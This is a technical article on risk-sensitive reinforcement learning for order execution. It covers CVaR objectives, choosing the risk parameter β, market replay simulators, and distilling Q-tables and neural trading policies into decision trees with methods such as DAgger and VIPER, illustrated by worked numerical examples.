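When CVaR covers the worst 40% of totals, the best policy is to protect a gain with a market order but to wait after a loss. After a loss, every possible total is among the worst 40%, so the best action is the one with the better average total, which is waiting. Moghimi and Ku describe the same pattern, in which an agent becomes more cautious after good results. When CVaR covers only the worst 10%, the best policy is reversed. A market order after a loss avoids the total of −3, and after a gain the agent can wait without worsening its CVaR.

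The example also shows time inconsistency. Suppose the agent has lost on the first order and now recalculates the CVaR of the second order alone, again over the worst 40%. The passive order has a CVaR of 0.875 and the market order 0.5, so the agent abandons its plan to wait. An agent that recalculates this way always sends the market order, and its CVaR for the total is 1.38 instead of 0.81.

A tree cannot represent the best policy in either case unless its inputs include the loss so far. Suppose the teacher follows the best policy for the worst 40%, and the market and the remaining position look the same after a gain and after a loss. The teacher sends a market order in 70% of cases and waits in 30%. A student tree has to put all these cases in one leaf, so it always sends a market order, the majority action. It agrees with the teacher 70% of the time, but its CVaR is 1.38. Always waiting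 would give a better CVaR, 1.06, and a better average. A larger tree with the same inputs would not help.

The remedy is to add the accumulated result to the state, both when training the teacher and when fitting the tree. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) calls this quantity the stock. It proves that, for a task of known length, the ordinary state, the stock and the time are enough to optimise a broad class of objectives for the final accumulated result, including combinations of its average with its CVaR or variance.

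Exponential utility is an exception, because the past result becomes a common factor:

E[exp(−θ(past + future))] = exp(−θ · past) × E[exp(−θ · future)]

The first factor is the same for every action available now, so it cannot change the choice. If the training discounts later rewards, the effective risk aversion shrinks with time, and the policy may need the time instead. The objectives therefore place different demands on a tree:

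| What the training penalises | Extra quantity the tree may need |
|---|---|
| Bad surprises at each step | None |
| Exponential utility of the total | Time, if the training discounts rewards |
| Variance or CVaR of the total | Result so far, and time |
| Average and CVaR of each step's reward | The cut-off chosen one step earlier |

A trader can easily read a test such as "loss so far above two ticks", but the cut-off in the last row is much harder to interpret because the agent chose it for its own calculation.

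Adding the accumulated result to the state also slows learning. One example in Vyetrenko and Xu's paper has four variables with 2, 2, 3 and 4 bins, or 48 states. Adding five bands for the loss so far would raise this to 240 and leave about a fifth as much training data for each state. Vyetrenko and Xu give this growth in the number of states as a drawback of including past rewards. Their method avoids it only because it penalises surprises at each step instead of the loss on the whole order.

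### Choosing β

β sets how unequally the agent weighs good and bad surprises. It does not cap the variance or the loss. If every reward becomes ten times larger, every Q-value does too, and the agent's choices stay the same. Leaving market impact aside, an agent at β = 0.5 would accept the passive order in the example for 1,000 shares or for 100,000. With a tick of one cent, the possible loss is $15 in one case and $1,500 in the other. A firm that can afford only the smaller loss needs a separate limit.

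A higher β can even increase the variance. The policy with the rare gain costs 3 cents in nine cases out of ten and gains 7 cents in the other. A second policy costs 0.5 or 3.5 cents with equal probability. Both cost 2 cents on average, but the first has a variance of 9 and the second 2.25. The agent prefers the second policy when β is below 0.25, but switches to the first above that value because its worst cost is 3 cents instead of 3.5.

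The practical way to choose β is to train an agent at each of several values and compare the results. Vyetrenko and Xu did this, and in their runs a higher β lowered both the average result and its variance. They leave the choice within an acceptable range to the trader's risk tolerance. The comparison should include the average cost, the variance and the CVaR over a stated share of outcomes, all measured on data not used in training. The firm has to repeat the comparison after changing the discounting or, for the reason given above, the bins. In a small grid problem that Moghimi and colleagues solved exactly, each of the six combinations of three levels of risk aversion and two ways of discounting had a different best plan.

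Simulated results may not carry over to the market. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Allocation* (Sinha, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared agents based on CVaR and on expectiles in simulations and on real prices, and the results suggested a notable gap between the two settings. A simulator can supply thousands of separate episodes for estimating risk, but a market has only one continuous history.

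The comparison should also include a simple benchmark. Moghimi and Ku trained agents to divide money among US shares, gold and cash, using daily prices from 2005 to 2024 and keeping the last fifth for testing. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the return-seeking agent whose trading records served as training data scores 100. The ± figures show the standard deviation across training runs.

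| Policy in the test period | Average score | CVaR score, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral agent | 100 ± 2 | 1 ± 2 |
| 20% weight on the average, 80% on CVaR | 85 ± 9 | 31 ± 16 |
| CVaR only | 87 ± 17 | 33 ± 41 |
| Equal amounts in all three assets | 89 | 41 |

Higher scores are better in both columns. Penalising CVaR considerably improved results in the worst quarter-year episodes, but the agents trained on CVaR alone varied so much between runs that a single run is weak evidence. Holding equal amounts of all three assets still gave a better average and a better CVaR than either risk-averse agent, so a tree that copied one of these agents perfectly would also have done worse than the equal split. Moghimi and Ku attribute the agents' weaker results to the training records, which came from an aggressive trader and contained few diversified portfolios.

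## Turning a table of trading decisions into a tree

Vyetrenko and Xu trained their execution agent on market data for a futures contract, a standard agreement to buy or sell something at a later date. They built a market simulator, selected a few inputs, divided each input's values into bins, trained a table of Q-values and turned the table into a decision tree. Because the tree matches the table exactly, any bad trading comes from the simulator, the inputs, the bins or the training.

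### Replaying the market

Vyetrenko and Xu's simulator replays recorded prices and volumes at several levels of the order book, together with every completed trade. The records do not show where a particular order stood in its queue or which orders other traders cancelled, so the simulator relies on assumptions about both. A new limit order joins the back of the queue and fills when enough recorded trades have reached it. Suppose 400 contracts are ahead of the agent's order and 200 behind it, and other traders cancel 100. Then 300 contracts remain ahead if the cancellations come from the front of the queue, and 400 if they come from the back. Assuming that cancellations come from the front fills passive orders sooner and makes waiting look better.

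Market orders need a further rule, because the recorded traders cannot react to them. Let v be the volume available at the best price on the other side of the book, o the size of the agent's order and C a fixed threshold:

- If v/o is greater than C, the replay continues unchanged.
- If v/o is C or less, the simulator jumps ahead. The next book that the agent sees is the recorded book from the moment when another trader next sent a market order in the same direction, or when the price next moved against the agent.

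Suppose C is 3 and the agent sells 50 contracts when buyers want 100 at $20.00. The ratio is 2, which is below C, so the simulator jumps ahead. If the recorded bid fell to $19.99 eight seconds later, the agent sees $19.99 immediately and gets one cent less for anything it sells during those eight seconds. After that, the simulated and recorded prices agree again. A sale of 25 contracts has a ratio of 4, which is above C, so it does not move the price.

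The rule therefore only brings forward a price move that was going to happen anyway. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator* (Hafsi and Vittori, 2024) points out that replay can generally represent only temporary impact, because the price has to return to its recorded path however much the agent sells. The simulated impact is also shortest in a rapidly falling market, where the next adverse move comes soon, but a real seller in such a market may find few buyers and push the price down further.

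To set C and the simulator's other parameters, Vyetrenko and Xu used the costs of a real trading strategy that did not involve learning. They ran the same strategy in the simulator and looked for the parameters that made the simulated costs most like the real ones, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(c) ln [P(c) / P̃(c)]

P(c) is the proportion of real executions that cost c, and P̃(c) is the proportion in the simulator. D is zero if the two distributions are identical. If 20% of real orders were expensive, a simulator in which 10% are expensive would have a D of 0.044, and one in which 30% are expensive would have a D of 0.026. The measure penalises a simulator more for making expensive orders too rare than too common, which is appropriate for a study of risk.

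This tuning is a strength of the study because real execution costs include market impact, which public order-book data cannot isolate. But it tests the simulator only on the benchmark strategy's orders, and two errors can cancel out. If passive orders fill too easily and market orders move the price too much, a strategy that uses both may still have realistic costs. An agent that mostly waits would then benefit from the easy fills and avoid the excessive impact.

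### Choosing the inputs

Many quantities could help the agent decide, including the spread, the volume at several price levels, volatility and the prices of related assets. A table cannot include them all. If every input has four bins and the agent has two actions, the table grows with the number of inputs as follows. The last column gives the training steps per Q-value when 10 million steps are divided equally.

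| Inputs | States | Q-values | Training steps per Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 512 | 19,531 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 1,221 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 131,072 | 76 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 | 5 |

In practice some combinations are much rarer than others, so their Q-values would be estimated from even fewer steps. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, had the same problem when they built a simulator from binned data. They tried adding the total volume at the best prices, in five bins, to their description of the order book. They dropped it because it reduced the number of observations in each cell, which made the estimates noisier, and did not make the simulator significantly more realistic.

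To reduce the number of inputs, Vyetrenko and Xu first estimated the Q-values as a weighted sum:

Q(s, a) ≈ Σ wⱼ φⱼ(s, a)

Each φⱼ is a quantity calculated from the state and the action, and wⱼ is its weight. The standard method, least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), finds the weights by solving a set of linear equations, Aw = b, where A and b summarise the simulated orders. With many inputs and limited data, the solution fits noise. Vyetrenko and Xu therefore used a variant called Dantzig-LSTD, from Geist, Scherrer and colleagues (2012), in *A Dantzig Selector Approach to Temporal Difference Learning*:

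minimise Σ |wⱼ| subject to |(Aw − b)ⱼ| ≤ λ for every j

The method allows each equation an error of up to λ and picks the weights with the smallest total size within that tolerance, which tends to make many of them exactly zero. In the simplest case, A is the identity matrix and the exact solution is w = b. If b is (0.8, 0.1, −0.3) and λ is 0.2, the weights are 0.6, 0 and −0.1, so the second input drops out. If λ is 0.3, only the first input remains. Standard linear-programming software can solve the general problem.

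Geist and colleagues proved an error bound that grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate inputs. At 95% confidence, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the bound by about 27% if the total size of the true weights stays the same. The proof assumes independent samples and the best possible λ. Neither assumption holds for a trading agent, because successive steps of the same order depend on each other and nobody knows the best λ in advance.

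The weights describe the value of only one policy, so Vyetrenko and Xu alternated between estimating the Q-values and switching to the policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value. They warn that this procedure, called least-squares policy iteration, may not converge and can oscillate between bad policies, but in practice it let them pick a small set of inputs.

A more serious weakness for this purpose is that they selected the inputs with a risk-neutral objective and penalised risk only afterwards. Suppose high volatility leaves the average result of a passive order unchanged but doubles its standard deviation. Volatility then has no effect on the risk-neutral Q-values, so the selection tends to drop it. Without it, the risk-sensitive agent trained next cannot distinguish a calm market from a volatile one at any value of β. A firm can avoid this by also keeping inputs that predict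 the spread of results, or by repeating the selection with risk-sensitive values.

### Sorting the inputs into bins

Vyetrenko and Xu illustrate the rest of the procedure with the 48-state example from the previous section, which has four inputs. X₁ is the position the agent still has to trade, and X₂, X₃ and X₄ are unnamed market variables. X₁ and X₂ have two bins each, X₃ has three and X₄ has four. Vyetrenko and Xu placed the boundaries so that the bins of each input held similar numbers of training samples, and then trained the Q-table.

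Bins of similar size are good for learning typical behaviour but can hide the extreme cases that matter most for risk. Suppose X₄ measures volatility and its top bin holds a quarter of the samples. The most volatile 1% of all samples make up only 4% of that bin. Suppose a passive order loses 10 ticks in those samples and gains 1 tick in the rest of the bin, while a market order always loses 0.5 ticks. For an agent with β = 0.5, the passive order has a risk-sensitive value of −0.22, compared with −0.5 for the market order, so the agent chooses the passive order throughout the bin, even where it loses 10 ticks.

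Raising β does not solve this. When β is above about 0.58, the agent sends market orders throughout the bin, including the 96% of moments when waiting would have gained a tick. A separate bin for the most volatile 1% would let the agent choose correctly in both cases, although the agent would have few samples to learn from in that bin. Growing a larger tree from the original table would not help, because the table has already merged the two cases.

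### From rows to branches

Vyetrenko and Xu convert the table into a tree with Hunt's algorithm, a 1966 method that many later tree-growing programs build on. According to the textbook chapter *Classification*, the algorithm splits the rows group by group, like the program in the first section, and stops dividing a group once all its rows have the same action.

Vyetrenko and Xu print six rows of one of their tables. The letters A, B, C₂ and D₁ to D₃ stand for bin boundaries whose values the paper does not give. X₃ is above C₂ in all six rows.

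| Row | X₁ | X₂ | X₄ | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or less | B or less | Above D₃ | Passive |
| 2 | Above A | B or less | Above D₃ | Passive |
| 3 | Above A | Above B | Above D₃ | Passive |
| 4 | Above A | Above B | D₂ to D₃ | Aggressive |
| 5 | Above A | Above B | D₁ to D₂ | Aggressive |
| 6 | Above A | Above B | D₁ or less | Aggressive |

Three rows are passive and three aggressive, so the Gini impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. These are the possible tests and the weighted impurity that each leaves:

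| Test | Rows that pass | Rows that fail | Impurity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₄ above D₃ | 3 passive | 3 aggressive | 0 |
| X₄ above D₂ | 3 passive, 1 aggressive | 2 aggressive | 0.25 |
| X₂ above B | 1 passive, 3 aggressive | 2 passive | 0.25 |
| X₄ above D₁ | 3 passive, 2 aggressive | 1 aggressive | 0.40 |
| X₁ above A | 2 passive, 3 aggressive | 1 passive | 0.40 |

Testing whether X₄ is above D₃ separates the actions completely, so these six rows need only one split. X₃ cannot separate them because it is in the same bin in every row. The paper does not state which measure was used to choose splits, and Hunt's algorithm works with several. *Classification* also describes entropy, another measure of how mixed a group is. Different measures can produce trees of different sizes, but every fully grown tree matches the table.

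The other 42 rows may need more tests. Sixteen of the 48 states have X₃ above C₂, and the printed fragment covers only six of them. None of those six has both X₂ at or below B and X₄ at or below D₃. If the agent waits in such a state, the tree would need a second test.

The tree is guaranteed to match the Q-table exactly if the program uses all 48 rows and does not stop early. Hunt's algorithm can fail to separate two rows with different actions only if their inputs are identical, which never happens because the table has one row for each state and one chosen action in each row. The algorithm can therefore keep splitting groups at bin boundaries until every leaf has a single action. If the program omits states that the agent never visited, the tree will still give an action for them, but that action depends on which leaf they reach and may differ from the table's.

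A tree that reproduces the table exactly is not necessarily small. This example has seven bin boundaries, so no path from the top to a leaf needs more than seven tests, but the tree could have anywhere from one to 48 leaves. The conversion also doesn't prevent overfitting, because the tree repeats any decision in the table that came from chance patterns in the training data. Vyetrenko and Xu suggest that an agent with fewer degrees of freedom may overfit less, but any such benefit here comes from the small number of states, not from converting the table into a tree.

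### Cheaper but riskier

In Vyetrenko and Xu's runs, the average result and its variance both fell as β rose, because the agent moved from waiting to paying the spread. At β = 0 it placed only passive orders, and at β = 1 only market orders. The instruction never changes in either case, so the tree is a single leaf, and only an agent between these extremes needs a tree with tests.

The task favours waiting because an episode continues until the agent has traded everything, with no deadline, and passive orders have no market impact in the simulator. By contrast, in one of Cheridito and Weiss's simulated markets, a large limit order to sell drove the price down. A risk-neutral agent might not always wait if it had an hour to finish and its limit orders could move the price.

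Vyetrenko and Xu report that the agent they compared with the benchmark, a strategy without learning, reduced execution cost by 32% but increased the standard deviation of the cost by 27%, which makes the variance about 61% higher. Their abstract describes the goal as minimising cost subject to constraints on its variance, but the method has no such constraint, since the trader picks β after seeing the results. A firm that wants a real constraint could reject every agent whose standard deviation exceeds the benchmark's, choose the cheapest of the rest and check it on new data.

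Vyetrenko and Xu do not give the size of the standard deviation relative to the average cost, so we can't tell whether the agent also had worse extreme losses. Suppose the costs of both strategies follow a normal distribution. The CVaR over the worst 2.5% of orders is then the average cost plus 2.34 standard deviations. If the benchmark costs 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, its CVaR is 3.34. The agent would then have an average cost of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.27, so its CVaR would be 3.65, about 9% worse. The two CVaRs are equal if the benchmark's standard deviation is about half its average cost, and below that the agent has both a lower average cost and a lower CVaR.

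In a comparable simulation, the ratio of standard deviation to average cost was much higher than a half. Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, trained a neural-network agent to buy a fixed amount within ten minutes. One of their benchmarks was the time-weighted average price strategy (TWAP), which trades equal amounts at regular intervals. Its standard deviation was 1.8 times its average cost. Another benchmark bought half of the volume at the best price every 25 seconds.

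| Strategy | Average cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-network agent | 0.259 | 0.631 |
| TWAP | 0.365 | 0.652 |
| Half of the best volume every 25 seconds | 0.343 | 0.378 |

The agent was 29% cheaper and slightly less risky than TWAP. It was also 24% cheaper than the rule based on available volume, but its standard deviation was 67% higher. The agent can therefore look safe or risky depending on the benchmark, and Vyetrenko and Xu describe their benchmark only as a strategy that does not use reinforcement learning.

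Vyetrenko and Xu also leave out information that a firm would need before using the tree. Their title calls the trees compact, but they do not give the number of leaves in the final tree. They also do not give the value of β behind the 32% saving or say whether they measured the saving on data kept out of training. They leave a comparison with neural-network agents to future work, along with the idea of reducing such networks to small trees. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) lists what an evaluation of execution should report, including the cost against a price fixed in advance, the probability that orders fill, rejected orders and tail outcomes. Vyetrenko and Xu measure cost against such a price, the mid-price when the order arrived, but report no figures for the other three. The 32% saving shows that the procedure can produce an agent that does well on average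 in its own simulator, but it is weak evidence about how the tree would perform in a crisis.

### What newer simulators add

Many researchers still replay recorded data without modelling how the market would react to the agent's orders. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) does so and acknowledges that other traders would adjust their quotes in a live market. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026), a study of futures trading, adds the algorithm's trades to the recorded volume as if its orders had never been in the queue. It describes this assumption as mild when the algorithm accounts for 4.5% of trading but strained at 6.9%. Vyetrenko and Xu's rule is crude, but an agent trained with it at least learns that large market orders have consequences. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading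 Environments*, warn that simulators with fixed or negligible trading costs can teach agents behaviour that fails in real execution.

Such rules can be checked against research on real trades. When a large order is split into many parts, its price impact grows roughly with the square root of its total size, so doubling the order raises the impact by about 41%. Part of the impact fades after the last trade. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 simulators against this pattern by adding series of market orders in five US stocks. Plain replay showed no impact. The simulator most similar to Vyetrenko and Xu's rule was a replay that permanently shifts all later prices whenever an order uses up the volume at the best price. In the test on shares of the chipmaker AMD, 95% of its peak impact remained after a wait ten times as long as the trading itself. In real markets,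 about half remains by then. Vyetrenko and Xu's rule errs in the other direction, because no impact remains once the recorded market has caught up.

Their rule also sets price impact to zero below the threshold C, but Espana and colleagues found that smaller orders can move the price too. In their queue-reactive simulator, the rates of new orders, cancellations and trades depend on queue lengths. When a trader bought everything offered at the best price, the price jumped and then partly fell back. When the trader bought only half, the price drifted upwards without jumping. In such a market, an agent trained with the threshold rule would wrongly treat the smaller order as having no impact.

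In other simulators, the reaction comes from simulated traders. Hafsi and Vittori used ABIDES, an open framework, to train an agent in a market with 1,000 traders who act at random, 102 who trade on an estimate of the asset's true value, 12 who follow price trends, and market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell. When a large order uses up the best offers, the market makers and others adjust, so impact arises without a fixed formula and depends on the chosen mix of traders.

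In *Right Place, Right Time*, Olby, Bacalum and colleagues (2025) use a commercial simulator of this type, made by their employer, to separate the cost of an agent's market impact from the cost of price movements that would have happened anyway. They run the same simulated day with and without the agent's orders, keeping the random events identical, and measure market impact as the difference in price at each trade. The same method would show how much of the 27% rise in standard deviation for Vyetrenko and Xu's agent came from waiting while the price moved and how much came from the agent's own orders. However, Olby and colleagues calibrated their simulator to only two days of trading in Hong Kong index futures, which is too little data to show how the market behaves under stress.

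Neural networks that generate streams of orders do not yet solve the problem. Nigmatulin and colleagues tested five of them, and all reacted too strongly to the added orders. On AMD's shares, the impact was 4 to 17 times that of real orders after adjusting for volatility and order size, and none of the networks showed a credible fall in impact after trading stopped. The researchers consider such generators unsuitable for training execution agents for now. They also found that the generators with the most realistic order streams did not reliably have the most realistic impact. A simulator that matches real markets on ordinary statistics can therefore still teach an agent the wrong trade-off between passive and aggressive orders.

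A simulator that reacts more realistically to the agent's trades can produce less realistic extremes. Noble and colleagues extended a queue-reactive simulator so that trades in one direction make trades in the other direction more likely for a while. This reproduces the slowing growth of impact and its partial reversal. Without this feedback, their test strategy always earned more when they let it hold a larger position. With it, profits levelled off or fell beyond a certain size. But before they added the feedback, the simulator's five-minute price changes included fewer extreme moves than real data, because nothing in the model represents sudden outside shocks. Replay includes every crash in the records but no lasting reaction to the agent. Both matter for a risk-sensitive agent, so a firm should compare the policy's average cost and CVaR in both kinds of simulator before relying on the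 table or the tree built from it.

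## Copying a neural network's decisions into a tree

A neural network with continuous inputs has no finite table like Vyetrenko and Xu's, so the student tree has to learn from a sample of the network's decisions and will get some of them wrong. The main methods differ in which states they sample and how much weight they give each error.

### Plain copying

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which here means fitting a classification tree to the teacher's recorded states and actions. Ringer and Tokic used this method. It works if the tree encounters the same kinds of states when trading as the teacher did.

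Suppose the teacher sells 100,000 shares in an hour and never has more than 30,000 left ten minutes before the end. The student tree copies it well but sometimes waits when the teacher would have sent a market order. After several such errors, the student has 60,000 shares left with ten minutes to go. The recorded data contains no state like this, so the tree was not fitted to choose the right action here. If the action at the leaf it reaches is to wait, the student falls further behind.

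Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, cite a bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps and ε the probability that the student errs in a state the teacher visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

student's expected cost ≤ teacher's expected cost + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of T because the student has T chances to make an error and each error can affect up to T steps. With 60 steps and an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one error is about 45%, and the bound allows an extra cost of 36 out of a possible 60. If errors had no effect on later states, the extra cost would be at most 0.6.

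This is a worst case. In Li and colleagues' tests, plain copies with up to 63 nodes scored 190.8 at balancing a pole on a cart, compared with the teacher's 200. An execution agent may also drift less than a robot would. Its errors change the number of shares left, but if its orders are small, they hardly affect the spread or volatility.

### Letting the tree act

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a 2011 method that corrects this drift. The first tree learns from the teacher's recorded decisions. The tree then trades in the simulator, and the teacher labels each state the tree reaches with the action it would have chosen. DAgger adds these state-action pairs to the earlier data, fits a new tree and repeats the process. In the example, the state with 60,000 shares left enters the data, probably with the label "market order", and the next tree can learn to catch up.

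DAgger needs a teacher that still runs and a simulator in which the tree can make mistakes safely. The teacher's labels may also be poor in the states those mistakes lead to, because a network that always sold on time had little training on states where it was behind schedule. Li and colleagues add that states the teacher would never encounter can change the tree's structure and make it less consistent with the teacher. This matters most when the firm keeps the network trading and uses the tree only to describe it, because some of the tree's few leaves then cover situations that don't arise.

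Another weakness of DAgger, in its usual form, is that it counts all disagreements equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows how misleading this can be with an artificial problem set in a corridor. The teacher walks to the left end, turns off there and collects a large reward. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher only at the turn but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees all the way but finds a reward almost as large at the other end. Counting errors favours the first student. A trading tree could fail in the same way if it matched the teacher for 59 minutes and then omitted the final market order.

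### Weighting states by what an error costs

Bastani and colleagues' own method, VIPER, uses the teacher's Q-values to measure the cost of an error. If V(s) is the value of the teacher's own action in state s, a student policy π loses

ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s))

The loss is zero when the student picks the teacher's action and large when it picks a much worse one. Standard tree-growing programs do not minimise this loss, so VIPER changes the sample instead. It gives each state the weight

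w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum runs over all actions a. This is the gap between the teacher's action and the worst one available. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run several episodes, with the teacher acting in the first round and the latest tree in later rounds, and record the teacher's action in every state.
2. Add these pairs to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample in which each state's chance of selection is proportional to w(s).
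4. Fit a tree to this sample with CART, a standard tree-growing program.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and keep the tree that does best in cross-validation.

For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 games each, then looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score. The inputs described the motion of the ball and paddle, and scores could range from −21 to 21. The sizes below count both tests and leaves, so a tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves.

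| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees were 4 to 27 times smaller. Bastani and colleagues think this is probably because VIPER concentrates on the states where an error is expensive. Even so, perfect play took 385 leaves. On the simulated running task that Ringer and Tokic also used, VIPER needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014 against its teacher's 4,189. At the other extreme, a single test and two leaves were enough to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The size of the tree depends mainly on the task, and no trading task is among these tests. (Bastani and colleagues' main aim was to prove properties of the trees, which small trees make easier.)

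Weighting the training states doesn't remove the need to collect new ones. When Li and colleagues ran VIPER on Pong using only games played by the teacher, it scored −7.6.

VIPER's weight can overstate the likely loss from a mistake when there are more than two actions. Suppose an agent can send a market order worth −5, a limit order at the best price worth −5.1, or a limit order far from the market worth −50. The weight is 45, but a tree is much more likely to confuse the two good actions, which would lose only 0.1. Removing actions that no sensible policy would take makes the weights more useful.

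### A teacher that fears stressed markets

With a risk-sensitive teacher, the weights also depend on how the teacher values risk. For example, 200 of 10,000 simulated orders might fall in stressed markets. An aggressive order in those markets costs 5 basis points (hundredths of a percent of the order's value). Waiting costs nothing with probability 0.8 and 40 basis points with probability 0.2, for an average of 8, so the teacher sends aggressive orders there. In calm markets it waits, and the two actions differ by only 0.1 basis points.

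For a risk-neutral teacher the stressed gap is 8 − 5 = 3. A teacher trained by Mihatsch and Neuneier's method with β = 0.5 values waiting at the number m that solves

0.8 × 0.5 × (0 − m) = 0.2 × 1.5 × (40 + m)

which gives m = −17.1. The stressed gap is then 12.1. Multiplying each gap by the number of orders gives the share of the sample that comes from stressed markets:

| Weighting | Gap in stressed markets | Total weight, stressed | Total weight, calm | Stressed share |
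|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Risk-neutral Q-values | 3.0 | 600 | 980 | 38% |
| Q-values with β = 0.5 | 12.1 | 2,429 | 980 | 71% |

If the tree has to put all these orders in one leaf, the leaf's action is to wait in the first two cases and to send aggressive orders in the third. Always sending aggressive orders costs 0.04 basis points more per order on average than always waiting, but it avoids the 40-point losses.

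The weights also affect which split a small tree makes first. Suppose the tree may have only one split, and the teacher also sends aggressive orders in the tenth of calm states that have little time left. Without weights, splitting on the time left reduces the Gini impurity most, because it separates 980 states, while a split on market stress separates only 200. The tree then waits in every stressed market where time isn't short. With either set of Q-value weights, the program splits on market stress instead. If no stressed order is short of time, the remaining errors cost 98 basis points in total, compared with 600 for the split on time, using the risk-neutral gaps.

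However, resampling cannot add information about stressed markets. In a new sample of 10,000 with β = 0.5, about 7,100 entries are copies of the same 200 states, or roughly 36 copies of each. If those states come from one crash, the tree may learn a threshold that applies only to that crash. A better remedy is to simulate more stressed markets first and then apply the weights.

For networks that output action probabilities but no Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability as the Q-value. This can remove most of the benefit of weighting states for a risk-sensitive teacher, because the log-probability measures how strongly the network prefers an action, not how much money is at stake. If the network chooses its preferred action of two with probability 0.99 in stressed markets and 0.9 in calm ones, the gaps between the two actions' log-probabilities are 4.6 and 2.2,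 and stressed states get only about 4% of the sample. Estimating the cost of each action separately, by simulating both from the same state, would restore the larger weights on stressed states.

### What VIPER's guarantee covers

Bastani and colleagues prove that the student's total loss equals the difference in performance:

Σ E[V(s) − Q(s, π(s))] = teacher's expected total reward − student's expected total reward

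The sum runs over the steps of an episode in which the student acts. The proof relies on Q(s, a) being the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. In the sum, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. From this equation, Bastani and colleagues derive a bound on how much worse the student can be than the teacher. The bound applies to a version of the method with a convex training loss, which tree-growing programs do not have. Bastani and colleagues call the tree version a heuristic, so even for a risk-neutral teacher, the bound motivates VIPER but does not guarantee how well a particular tree will perform.

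For a risk-sensitive teacher the equation itself fails, because the Q-value is no longer an average and the intermediate values don't cancel. No published result appears to repair this for decision trees, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose every order starts in the same state and the market becomes stressed at the first step with probability 2%. The student waits in stressed markets, where the teacher with β = 0.5 would send an aggressive order. VIPER's formula puts the loss at 0.02 × 12.1 = 0.24. But the teacher's objective also gives extra weight to the arrival of stress, because it is a bad surprise. If the value in calm markets is 0, the risk-sensitive value of the starting state is −0.29 under the teacher and −0.99 under the student, a loss of 0.70.

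The formula therefore understates the harm by almost two-thirds, even though it uses the risk-sensitive Q-values. In this example, weights that matched the teacher's objective would give stressed states 88% of the sample instead of 71%. VIPER's weights change in the right direction when the teacher is risk-averse, but not by enough. If the cross-validation in the last step compares only average rewards, it may also discard the tree that best preserves the teacher's risk aversion, so a firm should also compare the trees on the risk measure it cares about.

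Research on imitation without trees confirms that ordinary copying can lose a risk-sensitive expert's caution. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) shows that a student can visit the same states and choose the same actions about as often as the expert and still have a very different CVaR. Its method therefore also compares student and expert after giving more probability to the worst episodes, much like the extra weight on stress in the calculation above.

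Lazzati and Metelli (2025) come closest to a guarantee in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*. They try to match the expert's whole distribution of total rewards, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is at most ε, the CVaR over the worst share α of outcomes differs by at most ε/α. The guarantee is weak for extreme losses, since the CVaR over the worst 2.5% of outcomes could differ by up to 40 times the distance.

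Their simplest algorithm, RS-BC, is ordinary copying with the accumulated reward, rounded to a grid, added to the state. It counts how often the expert took each action for each combination of state, time and accumulated reward, and copies those frequencies. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the distance becomes small with enough recorded episodes, but the number of episodes their bound requires grows with the sixth power of the episode's length. In 50 small random problems, with 10,000 episodes each, the average distance was 0.005 for RS-BC and 0.068 for ordinary copying. When the expert's choices did not depend on past rewards, ordinary copying was slightly better, at 0.003 against 0.004.

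A teacher trained by Mihatsch and Neuneier's method belongs to this second group, and one trained on the CVaR of the whole order usually belongs to the first. In either case, RS-BC's guarantee does not apply to a student tree. RS-BC stores a full table and reproduces the expert's mix of actions, whereas a leaf of the tree merges many states and prescribes one action.

### When the teacher cannot be asked again

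If a firm has only records of the teacher's decisions, for instance because a supplier owns the network, DAgger and VIPER cannot label new states. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) presents EXPLAIN, a method designed for this case that trains on a fixed set of records. Each record must include the value of every action, so an ordinary log of orders is not enough.

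EXPLAIN uses the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the gain or loss from taking action a instead of following the teacher. It chooses the student's action probabilities π(a|s) to maximise

average of A(s, a) under π − η × Σ [π(a|s) − π_E(a|s)]²

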